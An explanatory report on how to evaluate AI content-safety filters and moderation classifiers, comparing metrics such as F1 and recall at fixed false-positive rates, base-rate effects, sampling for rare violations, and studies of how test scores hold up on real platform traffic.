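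For chatbot responses, even the choice of FPR limit can change which filter catches more harmful content. GLM had the second-highest F1, 81.3%, and Mistral's Shieldstral was well behind with 71.0%. At a 5% FPR, Shieldstral caught 65.7% of harmful responses and GLM caught 48.3%. At 10%, GLM was ahead, with 87.0% to Shieldstral's 76.3%. A team would therefore need to decide how many false alarms its reviewers can handle before choosing between the two.

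Iris isn't the best filter for every kind of request. At the 5% limit, it caught 61.1% of harmful requests about chemical weapons, while GLM, Qwen3.8 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B each caught 65.6%. It also trailed the best rival on hacking and on illegal activities. The chemical weapons gap is seven requests out of 157, so it could easily be due to chance, especially since the comparison uses the best result from eight rival configurations. On responses about chemical weapons, Iris led by 91.7% to 80.0%.

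Ovalle and colleagues also have a conflict of interest, because they built Iris, wrote its policy and created the test. Iris was trained on the policy through tens of thousands of labeled examples, whereas most of its rivals were only given the policy in a prompt. On public test sets with their original labels, Shieldstral's average F1 on responses was 85.3%, compared with 82.0% for Iris. The size of Iris's lead is therefore uncertain. DeepSeek's drop in recall from 87.3% to 46.6% is more convincing, because both figures come from the same model on the same items.

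The builders also chose Iris's depth by partial ROC AUC. They don't report which depth scored best on accuracy or full ROC AUC, so this choice isn't evidence that the metric changes which filter is chosen.

### When a benchmark stops separating filters

A metric can also fail to distinguish between filters. After Ovalle and colleagues removed items whose labels conflicted with their policy, many models exceeded 95% F1 on several of the public test sets. On requests, the average F1 was 94.2% for GLM, 94.1% for Iris, 94.0% for DeepSeek and 93.5% for Qwen3.8. On the builders' own test, the same four models' recall at a 5% FPR ranged from 46.6% to 78.6%.

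Ovalle and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks are approaching saturation, meaning that the best models score too high for the remaining differences to be informative. They may be right, but their results don't show whether the saturation comes from the test items or the metric. Removing disputed items makes a test easier. They also report only F1 on the public sets, and F1 at the default threshold doesn't measure how a filter would perform at a stricter one.

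Results for older filters suggest that the metric is at least part of the problem. *ExpGuard* reports an average F1 of 85.7% for its filter on public sets of prompts, but a recall of 58.1% at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), which left plenty of room for improvement. It would be worth checking whether the leading filters also tie at a strict FPR before giving up on a benchmark.

### Default thresholds

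A filter's F1 and miss rate depend on the threshold its developers happened to choose. Hu shows how much the resulting errors can differ. On six balanced test sets, he compared four dedicated safety filters with the average of six general-purpose language models. The last two columns below apply his error rates to content with different base rates:

| | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy if 50% of items violate | Accuracy if 1% violate |
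|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 74% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 80% | 95% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 88% | 87% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 73% | 96% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 82% | 81% |

All four dedicated filters raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose average, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed far more harmful content. WildGuard and Aegis did better than the average on both kinds of error, though each one's training data overlapped with one of the test sets.

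A buyer who compares filters by accuracy would choose WildGuard on the balanced test. If only 1% of items violated the rules, the same buyer would choose ShieldGemma, which misses half of the harmful content.

Models with similar accuracy can also make opposite kinds of mistakes. Across all seven of Hu's test sets, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini was 84.7% accurate and Google's Gemma-2-9B was 82.7% accurate. Although gpt-4.1-mini was more accurate, it missed 24.9% of harmful items, compared with 7.5% for Gemma. However, Gemma wrongly flagged 27.2% of harmless items, compared with 5.7% for gpt-4.1-mini.

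These error rates don't show which model would be better at a matched FPR. ShieldGemma misses so much partly because its policy covers only four types of harm, but its default threshold may also be too strict. The specialist test in *ExpGuard* supports the second explanation, at least for responses about finance, medicine and law:

| | F1 | Safe responses flagged by default | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
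|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard2 | 75.3% | 33.0% | 14.0% | 24.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 9.3% | 0.0% | 36.3% | 58.5% |

By F1, ShieldGemma looks useless and LlamaGuard2 looks decent, but ShieldGemma catches more than twice as many harmful responses when both are held to the same limit on false alarms. LlamaGuard2 got its high F1 by flagging so readily that it also flagged a third of the safe responses. This raised its F1 because violations were common in the test.

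Small changes to a prompted language model's instructions can have the same effect as moving its threshold. Hu's models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to pass it. When he swapped the letters on one test set, Gemma's false alarms fell from 25% to 6% and its misses rose from 12% to 30%. A buyer who compared error rates might have thought it was a different model, although the weights and test items were the same.

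Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested seven models that judge images, wording the same task in 15 ways. For a typical input, the score varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and test set. When they chose the best wording by negative log-likelihood, an average that penalizes confident errors, two of the seven models had an ROC AUC below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing. Choosing by ROC AUC would have ruled those wordings out.

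### When the metrics agree

The filter from *ExpGuard* is a good example of a winner that doesn't depend on the metric. On specialist prompts, it beat WildGuard, which had the next-highest F1, on all of these measures:

| | ExpGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 93.3% | 84.4% |
| Miss rate at the default threshold | 10.5% | 24.7% |
| FPR at the default threshold | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 86.2% | 67.0% |
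| Recall at 5% FPR | 91.3% | 78.2% |

ExpGuard has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms at the default thresholds, so it must also have higher accuracy, higher F1 and lower expected loss. This holds for any base rate and any weight given to a miss, as long as all misses count equally. The developers also wrote this test, so the size of the lead may not carry over to other tests, but the choice of metric didn't produce the lead.

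A big lead on F1 doesn't guarantee this kind of agreement. On specialist responses, ExpGuard's F1 lead over WildGuard was even larger, 92.7% to 77.4%. Yet they tied on recall at a 1% FPR, and at 5% ExpGuard led only 86.6% to 82.0%. At their default thresholds, ExpGuard flagged 6.8% of safe responses and WildGuard only 1.1%, so much of the F1 gap came from WildGuard's higher threshold for flagging.

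On public sets of chatbot responses, a different filter comes first on each of four metrics. WildGuard has the highest average F1, Llama-Guard3 has the highest recall at a 1% false positive rate, MD-Judge has the highest recall at a 5% false positive rate, and the "defensive" version of Aegis has the lowest miss rate.

A buyer who chose ExpGuard would lose little whichever metric turned out to matter, because it is within about three percentage points of the winner on all four. But choosing Aegis for its miss rate of 20.7% would be a mistake for most platforms, because it flags 40.3% of the safe responses.

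### Severity

None of these comparisons separates severe violations from mild ones. Hu reduced every test set to safe and unsafe items, as did Chegini and colleagues, and *ExpGuard* labels the type of harm but not its degree. The Iris test labels each harmful request as clearly harmful or in a gray area, but its published results combine the two groups, and a clear violation isn't necessarily severe.

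Results by category come closer to measuring severity, because instructions for chemical weapons are usually more dangerous than pornography. At the 5% limit, a buyer concerned mainly with requests about chemical weapons might choose a filter other than the overall leader, though only those seven requests support that choice. *BingoGuard* still provides the most direct evidence on severity. In its results, GPT-4o led ShieldGemma overall but trailed it by one percentage point on the most severe responses.

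There is good evidence that a limit on false alarms can change which filter a buyer should choose, but hardly any on whether accounting for severity can. Reversals as large as the one between filters A and B may be rare, or they may be common but go unnoticed because few developers publish recall by severity. The strict false-alarm limits in these studies affect severe content, because a higher threshold makes a filter miss more violations. But the studies don't show whether the extra misses are mostly insults or mostly threats.

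### When to expect a reversal

Changing the metric is most likely to reverse the ranking when the filters have very different false positive rates at their default thresholds. The F1 comparison is then between a lenient filter and a strict one, as it was with LlamaGuard2 and ShieldGemma. A buyer can usually spot this from the published false positive rates. If a developer publishes only F1, the buyer should ask for the false positive rate before relying on the score.

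Clustered scores are harder to spot because they can cause a reversal even when the default rates are similar. DeepSeek flagged fewer safe requests than Iris by default but still did much worse at the 5% FPR limit. The warning sign was that DeepSeek's default FPR was above the limit and its scores left little room to adjust the threshold. A buyer can check for this by testing whether the percentage of harmless items clustered at the highest scores exceeds the limit.

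Uneven performance across categories matters when the buyer's traffic differs from the test. Suppose one filter catches 90% of insults and 50% of threats, and another catches 70% of each. The first has higher recall only when insults outnumber threats. A buyer with results for each category can recalculate the average for the mix of violations on their own platform, but that average still won't account for some categories being more harmful than others.

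Comparing filters at the same FPR removes the effect of default thresholds, but only if the limit holds on the content the filter will see. Weng and colleagues set thresholds to flag at most 5% of safe items on one set of images, then applied them unchanged to a second benchmark. On the second benchmark, the average FPR was above 5% for every scoring method they tried, including those calibrated on labeled data. Ovalle and colleagues warn of the same problem with Iris and advise teams to choose thresholds on a labeled sample of their own conversations. A buyer comparing several filters should do this for each one, because if one filter's FPR rose to 8% while another's stayed at 5%, the first would look better than it is.

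## How can misses be counted when severe content is rare?

To compare filters on its own traffic, a platform has to find out what each one missed, and small tests can make a filter look better than it is. Suppose a filter catches all 100 severe items in a test. Its true miss rate could still be about 3%, because a filter that misses 3% of severe items has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of catching 100 in a row. If a test has *n* severe items and the filter misses none, the highest miss rate *m* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies:

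(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* is about 3/*n*

Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. They use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

To show that a filter's miss rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 severe items with no misses, or about 475 with one miss. In the two-filter example, one message in 10,000 is severe, so a random sample needs about 3 million messages to contain 300 severe ones. At ten seconds per message, labeling the whole sample would take more than 8,000 hours.

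Telling a bad filter from a good one takes far fewer labels. Out of 20 threats, Filter A would miss about 12 and Filter B about one. But finding 20 threats by random sampling still requires labeling about 200,000 messages.

### Counting what the filter left alone

To calculate recall, a developer needs to know how many of the items the filter didn't flag are violations. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, estimate this by labeling a sample of those items. They tested the approach on a simple keyword filter and 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, and 58% of those were toxic. Of the comments it left up, 4.1% were toxic, which works out to about 67,000 misses and a recall of 33%, even though the filter's accuracy was nearly 95%.

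The number of labels needed depends on how rare the misses are. The first three rows below come from Wei and colleagues, and the last applies the same formula to a rarer harm:

| Share of items that violate the rules | Random labels to estimate it within 20% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 |
| 0.01% | about 960,000 | about 3.8 million |

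Misses also get harder to count as a filter improves. Filter B leaves 986,505 messages unflagged, and only five of them are threats, or about one in 200,000. Estimating that share to within 20% would require labeling about 19 million messages, 19 times as many as in the whole trial.

### What flagged and reported content leaves out

Companies already have labels for much of the content that their filters flagged, because moderators reviewed it. If a developer tests Filter A on those labels alone, the test includes the 40 threats that A flagged and none of the 60 it missed, so A's measured recall on threats is 100%. If the developer adds user reports, and users report one in ten of the missed threats, the test gains six misses and A's measured recall falls only to 40/46, or 87%, when its true recall is 40%. Filter B's measured recall would be 99% or 100%, so most of the gap between the two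 filters disappears.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a test's recall looks too high if only the patients who test positive go on to get the definitive test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found |
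|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans, and 5 of those 40 had cancer. If the 40 are typical, there are about 50 cancers among the 400, compared with about 67 among the patients with abnormal scans, and the scan's recall is only about 57%.

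That correction depends on five patients. If four of the 40 had cancer instead of five, the estimate would be 62.5%. The correction also assumes that doctors didn't choose those 40 because they seemed ill. A good filter usually has few false negatives, and the rest of the paper's title states that such corrections are inadequate in that case.

User reports can still show that a recall figure is too high. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that each confirmed report of a violation that the platform left up is a miss. The confirmed reports are therefore a minimum number of misses, which puts a ceiling on recall:

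recall ≤ correct removals / (correct removals + confirmed misses)

In their example, a platform removes 1,000,000 items and later confirms 140,000 misses through user reports. Even if every removal was correct, recall can't be above 87.7%, so the platform has not met a 95% target. This holds no matter which users report or how often. But the 1,000,000 must include removals by every system that removes this kind of content, and some of the 140,000 may not be real misses.

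The ceiling doesn't show how far below it the true figure is. Filter A's 87% is a valid ceiling, but it is 47 points above the true figure. If few users report anything, the ceiling is close to 100%, and Agarwal and colleagues would call such a filter unexamined rather than clean. In its reporting template, the EU asks platforms for the recall of their automated removals, which they can't calculate without checking the content they left up.

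### How Pinterest samples what users see

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, measures violations by sampling content whether or not anyone has flagged it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which has run daily for over a year. It estimates prevalence:

prevalence = views of violating items / views of all items

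An image that a million people see therefore counts a million times as much as one that a single person sees. Each day, the system draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to a weight:

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk scores come from Pinterest's existing safety models. Using them brings 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample as weighting by views alone. The constant gives every item some chance of selection, even if its score is zero.

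This sample has far too many risky items to represent the site, so the next step undoes the weighting. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, which dates from 1943, divides each draw's views by its chance of selection:

estimated prevalence = sum over violating draws (views / chance) / sum over all draws (views / chance)

If we ignore the small constant, the chance is proportional to views times score, so the views cancel and each draw counts as 1/score. An image that scores 0.5 is 50 times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular one that scores 0.01, so it counts one-fiftieth as much. Suppose the system makes ten draws:

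| Risk score | Draws | Violating draws | Weight per draw | Total weight | Violating weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | | 534 | 14 |

Three of the ten draws violate the rules, but the estimated prevalence is 14/534, or 2.6%.

The system also calculates a 95% confidence interval from how much the weighted draws vary. For these ten draws, the interval is 2.6% plus or minus 4.5 percentage points, so the estimate is nearly useless. Pinterest typically labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, which is enough to detect a relative change of about 5 to 6.5% between one week and another.

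An LLM does most of the labeling, using the written policy and the image to produce a verdict with a short reason. Before Pinterest uses a new measurement, it compares the LLM's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and afterwards people keep checking a random part of each sample. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review. On one policy, recall ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it, depending on the model.

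Across policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues note that many harms go unreported and that some people don't report content they went looking for. A fall in user reports is therefore weak evidence that a filter is missing less.

### Using the same design to estimate recall

Pinterest measures prevalence, but a developer could use the same kind of sample to estimate a filter's recall. The sample would have to include content that the filter removed. Removed content gets few views, so it makes sense to count items instead of views and to draw each one with a chance proportional to its risk score alone. Then:

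estimated recall = sum over flagged violating draws (1 / chance) / sum over all violating draws (1 / chance)

Suppose the ten draws in the table came from such a sample, and the filter flagged both violations that scored 0.5 but missed the one that scored 0.1. Its estimated recall is 4/14, or 29%, whereas a plain count would give two out of three. To estimate recall on severe content, the developer would include only the severe violations.

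The method fails for severe items with risk scores near zero. Suppose 40 of the 100 threats in the two-filter example are openly worded and score 0.5, while the other 60 use coded language and score 0.001. Insults score 0.5, and harmless messages score 0.01 on average. A sample of 10,000 draws will contain about 13 open threats, but only about one such sample in 25 will contain any coded threats.

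If a filter catches the open threats and misses the coded ones, its true recall is 40%. In 24 out of 25 samples, the estimated recall is 100%, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero because the sample contains no misses. In the remaining sample, one coded threat counts as much as 500 open ones, and the estimate falls to about 3%.

An ordinary random sample of 10,000 messages would include a coded threat about 45% of the time. Weighting by risk lowers that chance to 4%. Raising the small constant to 0.01 would increase it to about 23%, but the sample would then contain only about eight open threats.

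Relying too heavily on risk scores can also make an overall estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power, so that about a fifth of the draws were violations. The confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with ordinary scores, because a few draws with very large weights dominated the result. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) reports simulations in which targeted sampling reduced the variance of estimates but sometimes added bias.

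Dividing items into groups before sampling helps somewhat. Wei and colleagues grouped unflagged comments from six Reddit forums by risk score, which reduced the number of labels needed by 15 to 42%. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a simulation for the Reserve Bank of Australia in which grouping cut the spread of a recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

Grouping can also help when the risk score is poor. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) estimated error rates on a small breast cancer dataset where weighted sampling was slightly less efficient than random sampling. Weighted sampling within groups was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling.

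But even with grouping, 60 coded threats among nearly a million low-scoring messages are very hard to find. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) presents a method that changes items' chances of being sampled as labels come in, for data where the rare class can be one item in a million. Even this method probably can't target coded threats until a few have been found. A developer might do better with risk scores from a separate model that doesn't share the filter's blind spots, or with a search for coded phrases that specialists already know.

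### When the rater makes mistakes

An LLM can label a million messages, but when severe content is rare, even a small error rate can badly distort the result. Suppose an LLM labels every message in the two-filter example, correctly labeling 90 of the 100 threats and wrongly marking 1% of the other messages as threats. The test then has 90 real threats and 9,999 false ones, and the measured base rate is 1.01% instead of 0.01%.

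The comparison between the filters becomes almost meaningless too. If the LLM's false alarms fall at random, nearly all the messages it labels as threats are harmless ones that both filters correctly left alone. Filter A would seem to catch 1.8% of threats and Filter B 2.2%, when the true figures are 40% and 95%. At Pinterest, however, the false alarms usually fall on borderline content, which would favor a filter that also flags such content.

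The Rogan-Gladen correction, from 1978, removes the rater's errors from a measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate − rater's FPR) / (rater's recall − rater's FPR)

Here that gives (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which is 0.01%, the correct answer. But the developer's estimate of the rater's FPR has to be almost exactly right. If the developer thinks the FPR is 0.98%, the corrected rate is 0.03%, about three times the true rate. If the developer thinks it is 1.02%, the corrected rate is negative. To get within 50% of the true base rate, people would have to check the LLM's labels on nearly 20 million harmless messages, which would be harder than labeling the original million themselves.

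*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how heavily the correction can depend on one validation result. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, using a validation study in which one of 32 uninfected people had tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected figure would have been about 5.6%.

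A rater that catches very little causes a different problem, because the correction becomes unstable when recall is barely above the FPR (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an extreme case at a food-ordering chatbot company. Human reviewers found 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the automated check passed all 100. An LLM's notes had recorded many such problems, but the check didn't use them and was triggered only by crashes and a few fixed rules. The correction can't recover the true rate from a check that flags nothing.

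Pinterest deals with the problem mainly by preventing false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% would make about half of the measured violations false, so the company adjusts its instructions to the LLM to keep the FPR low. It applies the correction when the FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the difference between the LLM's and human reviewers' results gets close to the smallest change the system can reliably detect.

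For a rarer harm, having people recheck everything the LLM marks as severe may be more practical. In the two-filter example, they would recheck 10,089 messages, about 1% of the total, and remove the false threats. The ten threats the LLM missed would still count as harmless, so threats that both a filter and the LLM miss would stay hidden.

### OpenAI's estimates of rare conversations

OpenAI published estimates of this kind in October 2025, when it announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in distress:

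| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

In the first row, the share of users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. At these rates, a random sample would need about 600,000 messages to contain 300 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 3 million to contain 300 with signs of psychosis or mania.

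OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers significantly. In a footnote, it explains that detecting a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false alarms. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The announcement doesn't give the detection system's precision or recall, and those could change the estimates a lot. Suppose 0.05% is the raw share of messages the system flagged. If the system has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.02%, the true share is about 0.03%. If it has 50% recall and no false positives, the true share is 0.1%. OpenAI may already have corrected for such errors, but readers can't check this.

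### Deliberately hard test sets

Because these conversations are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on examples chosen because they are likely to produce bad responses. On more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders found that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI says that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, so the result doesn't mean that the updated model mishandles 9% of real conversations about suicide.

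Developers can test filters in the same way, with a set made up mostly of the violations that are hardest to catch. This gives them plenty of misses to study, but it can also put the filters in the wrong order. Suppose that 10% of real threats use coded language, and a hard test set raises that share to 90%:

| | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Open threats missed | 1% | 8% |
| Coded threats missed | 50% | 30% |
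| Miss rate on real threats | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| Miss rate on the hard test | 45.1% | 27.8% |

A buyer who relied on the hard test would choose the second filter, which misses more threats in real use. Separate miss rates for open and coded threats would prevent this mistake only if the buyer knew what share of real threats are coded, and sampling is least likely to find the coded ones.

How a developer collects the hard examples also matters. If two filters each miss a different 10% of threats, then on a test built from the first filter's misses, the first will have a miss rate of 100% and the second a miss rate of zero. Such a test is useful for checking whether a new version fixes old mistakes, but it doesn't compare the two filters fairly.

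*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tries to estimate how often language models produce a certain kind of bad output when such failures are rare. Two thousand test runs per model typically showed no failures, and measuring the rates directly took a few hundred thousand. The researchers instead altered a model in stages until failures became common, then followed the trend back to the original model. Their estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts. If a similar method worked for filters, it would be accurate enough to distinguish Filter A from Filter B, whose miss rates on threats differ by a factor of 12, but not a filter that misses 1% of threats from one that misses 2%.

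## Do test scores predict what a filter misses in use?

No published study appears to have tested this directly by comparing several filters' scores on the usual metrics with the number of severe violations each one missed after deployment. The nearest evidence comes from studies that tried filters on random samples of real posts, and from figures that platforms publish about themselves.

### What a direct test would need

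Researchers would first record each filter's accuracy, F1, ROC AUC, PR AUC, recall at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) and recall on severe items. They would then run all the filters on the same live traffic and have raters look for severe content that each filter missed. Finally, they would rank the filters by severe misses and check which metric's ranking came closest.

Much of this could happen without risk to users, because new filters can score messages silently while the old one makes the decisions. But a silent trial doesn't show how people change their behavior once a filter blocks their messages. To learn that, the platform would have to let each filter act on a random share of users.

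Three filters would be too few, because a metric with no predictive value would still rank them correctly one time in six. If researchers tried six such metrics with independent rankings, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one ranked all three filters correctly. With five filters, the chance that at least one of the six metrics ranked them all correctly would fall to about 5%.

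Parts of this design exist already. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) covers user engagement with chatbots, not safety, but its method would suit filters. The researchers froze an offline evaluator, then compared its predictions with the results of later randomized experiments. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) measured prevalence inside a live experiment on content filtering. An LLM's labels put one category of content at 3.6% of views without the filtering change and 2.9% with it. A cheaper measure based on machine-learning scores gave 3.8% and 2.8%, so it overstated the benefit.

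Researchers can also test a real filter in randomized trials. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two, with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods. In the first, Nextdoor hid content from the newsfeeds of half the users if Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 0.70 or more. This cut their views of offensive content by only 12%, probably because the filter covered only part of what they saw. However, the researchers also used Perspective's scores to decide what counted as offensive, so a threat that Perspective scored low wouldn't have appeared in the results.

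The clearest comparison of offline and deployed recall comes from *AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on keyword spotting, the software that listens for a device's wake phrase. On an offline test set, a new model's recall was 3% better than the old model's at the same false positive rate. In real use, it was 16% better. The offline test ranked the models correctly but greatly understated the new model's advantage. Its recordings were ones that the current or older models had picked up, so it contained few of the phrases that only the new model could catch. A filter test built from previously flagged posts has the same weakness.

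### Hate-speech filters on a real day of Twitter

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested hate-speech filters on a random sample of tweets from 21 September 2022. They drew 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, and three people labeled every tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful. They also ran the filters on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a set of functional tests for known difficulties in detecting hate speech.

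| Test material | Average precision |
|---|---|
| HateCheck functional tests | 87.2% |
| Academic datasets | 40.0% |
| A representative day of Twitter | 9.4% |

The best filter could not reach both 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold in any language or country. Tonneau and colleagues concluded that platforms shouldn't let these filters remove posts without human review. To find more than 80% of the hateful tweets, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets. For English, that means 5.1 million tweets a day, which would take about 1,800 people working eight-hour shifts at ten seconds per tweet. If moderators read only the top 1%, they would find 20 to 40% of the hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries.

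In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap on Nigerian Twitter. Thirteen models trained on their data had a mean average precision of 74% on held-out examples from the same collection, 82% on tweets the models had scored highly, and 21% on a random sample. With the best model, reviewing 1% of tweets would catch 60% of the hate, and reviewing 10% would catch 76%. The random sample of about 30,000 tweets contained only 49 hateful ones, so the figures for real traffic are rough.

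### Did the tests pick the right filter?

A buyer could still use inflated scores to choose a filter if the best filter on the test were also the best in use. The 13 models in *NaijaHate* ranked in nearly the same order on the held-out examples as on the random tweets, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

Those 13 models were all trained on the same data and scored on the same test. A model trained on HateXplain, a dataset of American posts, scored 84.2% on held-out HateXplain examples, higher than any of the 13 scored on their test. But on random Nigerian tweets, its average precision was 0.6%. Buyers who compare the scores that developers publish on their own tests are also comparing models with different training data and different tests.

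The results by language from *HATEDAY* are more mixed. Each comparison included Perspective, two general-purpose language models (Aya 23 and Llama 3.1) and the best open-source hate-speech model for that language:

| Language | Best on academic datasets | Best on HateCheck | Best on real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Open-source model | Perspective | Perspective |
| English | Perspective | Perspective | Perspective |
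| French | Perspective | Perspective | Perspective |
| German | Open-source model | Open-source model | Open-source model |
| Indonesian | Open-source model | not covered | Perspective |
| Portuguese | Perspective | Perspective | Perspective |
| Spanish | Open-source model | Perspective | Perspective |
| Turkish | Aya 23 | not covered | Perspective |

In four of the eight languages, the filter that scored best on academic datasets was not the best on real tweets. In Indonesian, the open-source model scored 90.2% on academic data, compared with 65.5% for Perspective, but on real tweets it scored 3.5%, compared with Perspective's 11.1%. Some open-source models may have been trained on the same academic datasets, which would give them an unfair advantage on those tests.

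HateCheck inflated the scores most, yet the filter that scored highest on it was the right choice in all six languages it covers. Always guessing Perspective would have been right in seven of the eight languages, though, so this is weaker evidence for HateCheck than it seems. Both studies used average precision throughout and counted all hate equally, so we can't tell from them which offline metric best predicts severe misses.

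### Bluesky's filter on three sets of posts

A system's score can also depend on how the researchers picked the test posts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared Bluesky's own moderation with four general-purpose models that had the platform's policy in their prompts:

| F1 | Posts that Bluesky had labeled | Random posts |
|---|---|---|
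| Gemini 3.5 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's system | 0.91 | 0.22 |

The five systems score almost the same on posts that Bluesky had already labeled, where Bluesky's recall is 100% by definition, but their scores differ widely on random posts. In a further set of unlabeled posts that closely resembled labeled ones, people judged 34.6% to be unsafe. Bluesky had flagged none of them, so its F1 was zero.

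Bluesky's F1 of 0.22 on random posts is probably too low. It matches the reported recall of 12%, but the paper also reports that Bluesky flagged 0.6% of these posts, with perfect precision, and that people judged 2.7% of them unsafe. Those figures imply a recall of 22% and an F1 of 0.36, which would still put Bluesky last.

The random set is weak evidence about misses because it contains only 27 unsafe posts. GPT-5.6 caught 58% of them and Gemini 67%, a difference of two or three posts. Most of the gap in their F1 scores comes from GPT-5.6's false alarms.

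### Why scores fall in real use

Some of the fall comes from the base rate, which affects average precision even when a filter misses the same share of hate. Hateful posts make up about 31% of English hate-speech datasets but 0.16% of the random Nigerian tweets. A filter that catches 60% of those hateful tweets by flagging 1% of all tweets has a precision of about 10%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be 97% on a dataset that is 31% hateful. A drop in average precision from 87% to 9% therefore doesn't mean that a filter misses many times more hate. The review figures are better evidence about misses, because they show directly how much hate lies outside the top 1% or 10% of scores.

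Real traffic also contains more harmless content that looks like a violation. In Portuguese, offensive tweets that weren't hateful outnumbered hateful ones by 19 to 1. Across all the samples in *HATEDAY*, such tweets made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets. They push hateful tweets down the ranking, and an operator who raises the threshold to avoid them will miss more hateful tweets.

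Filters also meet topics that their training data barely covered. Political hate made up as much as 66% of all hate in the Twitter samples but is much rarer in academic datasets. In 10 of the 12 samples, it was overrepresented among the hateful tweets that fell outside the top 1% of scores. Filters did better in languages and countries where the targets of hate in research datasets matched those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), but performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of labeled data. Some of these misses are debatable because raters disagreed about the missed tweets more often than about hateful tweets in general.

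A filter's errors also depend on language. Perspective and the open-source models did better in European languages than in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. In *NaijaHate*, the model trained on American posts gave high hate scores to a Hausa phrase meaning "how are you" because one of its words is spelled like an antisemitic slur.

A filter's accuracy also depends on where the text comes from. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that hate-speech detectors did much worse on text written by people than on text written by language models, so a test set of generated examples may overstate how well detectors work on human writing. The detectors also did worse on output from models whose safety training had been bypassed, and the size of the drop varied by type of detector.

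No fixed test set can fully represent people who adapt to the filter. Operators of Instagram accounts that post real violence told CBS News that they typically delete paid promotions after 24 hours so that Instagram doesn't flag them.

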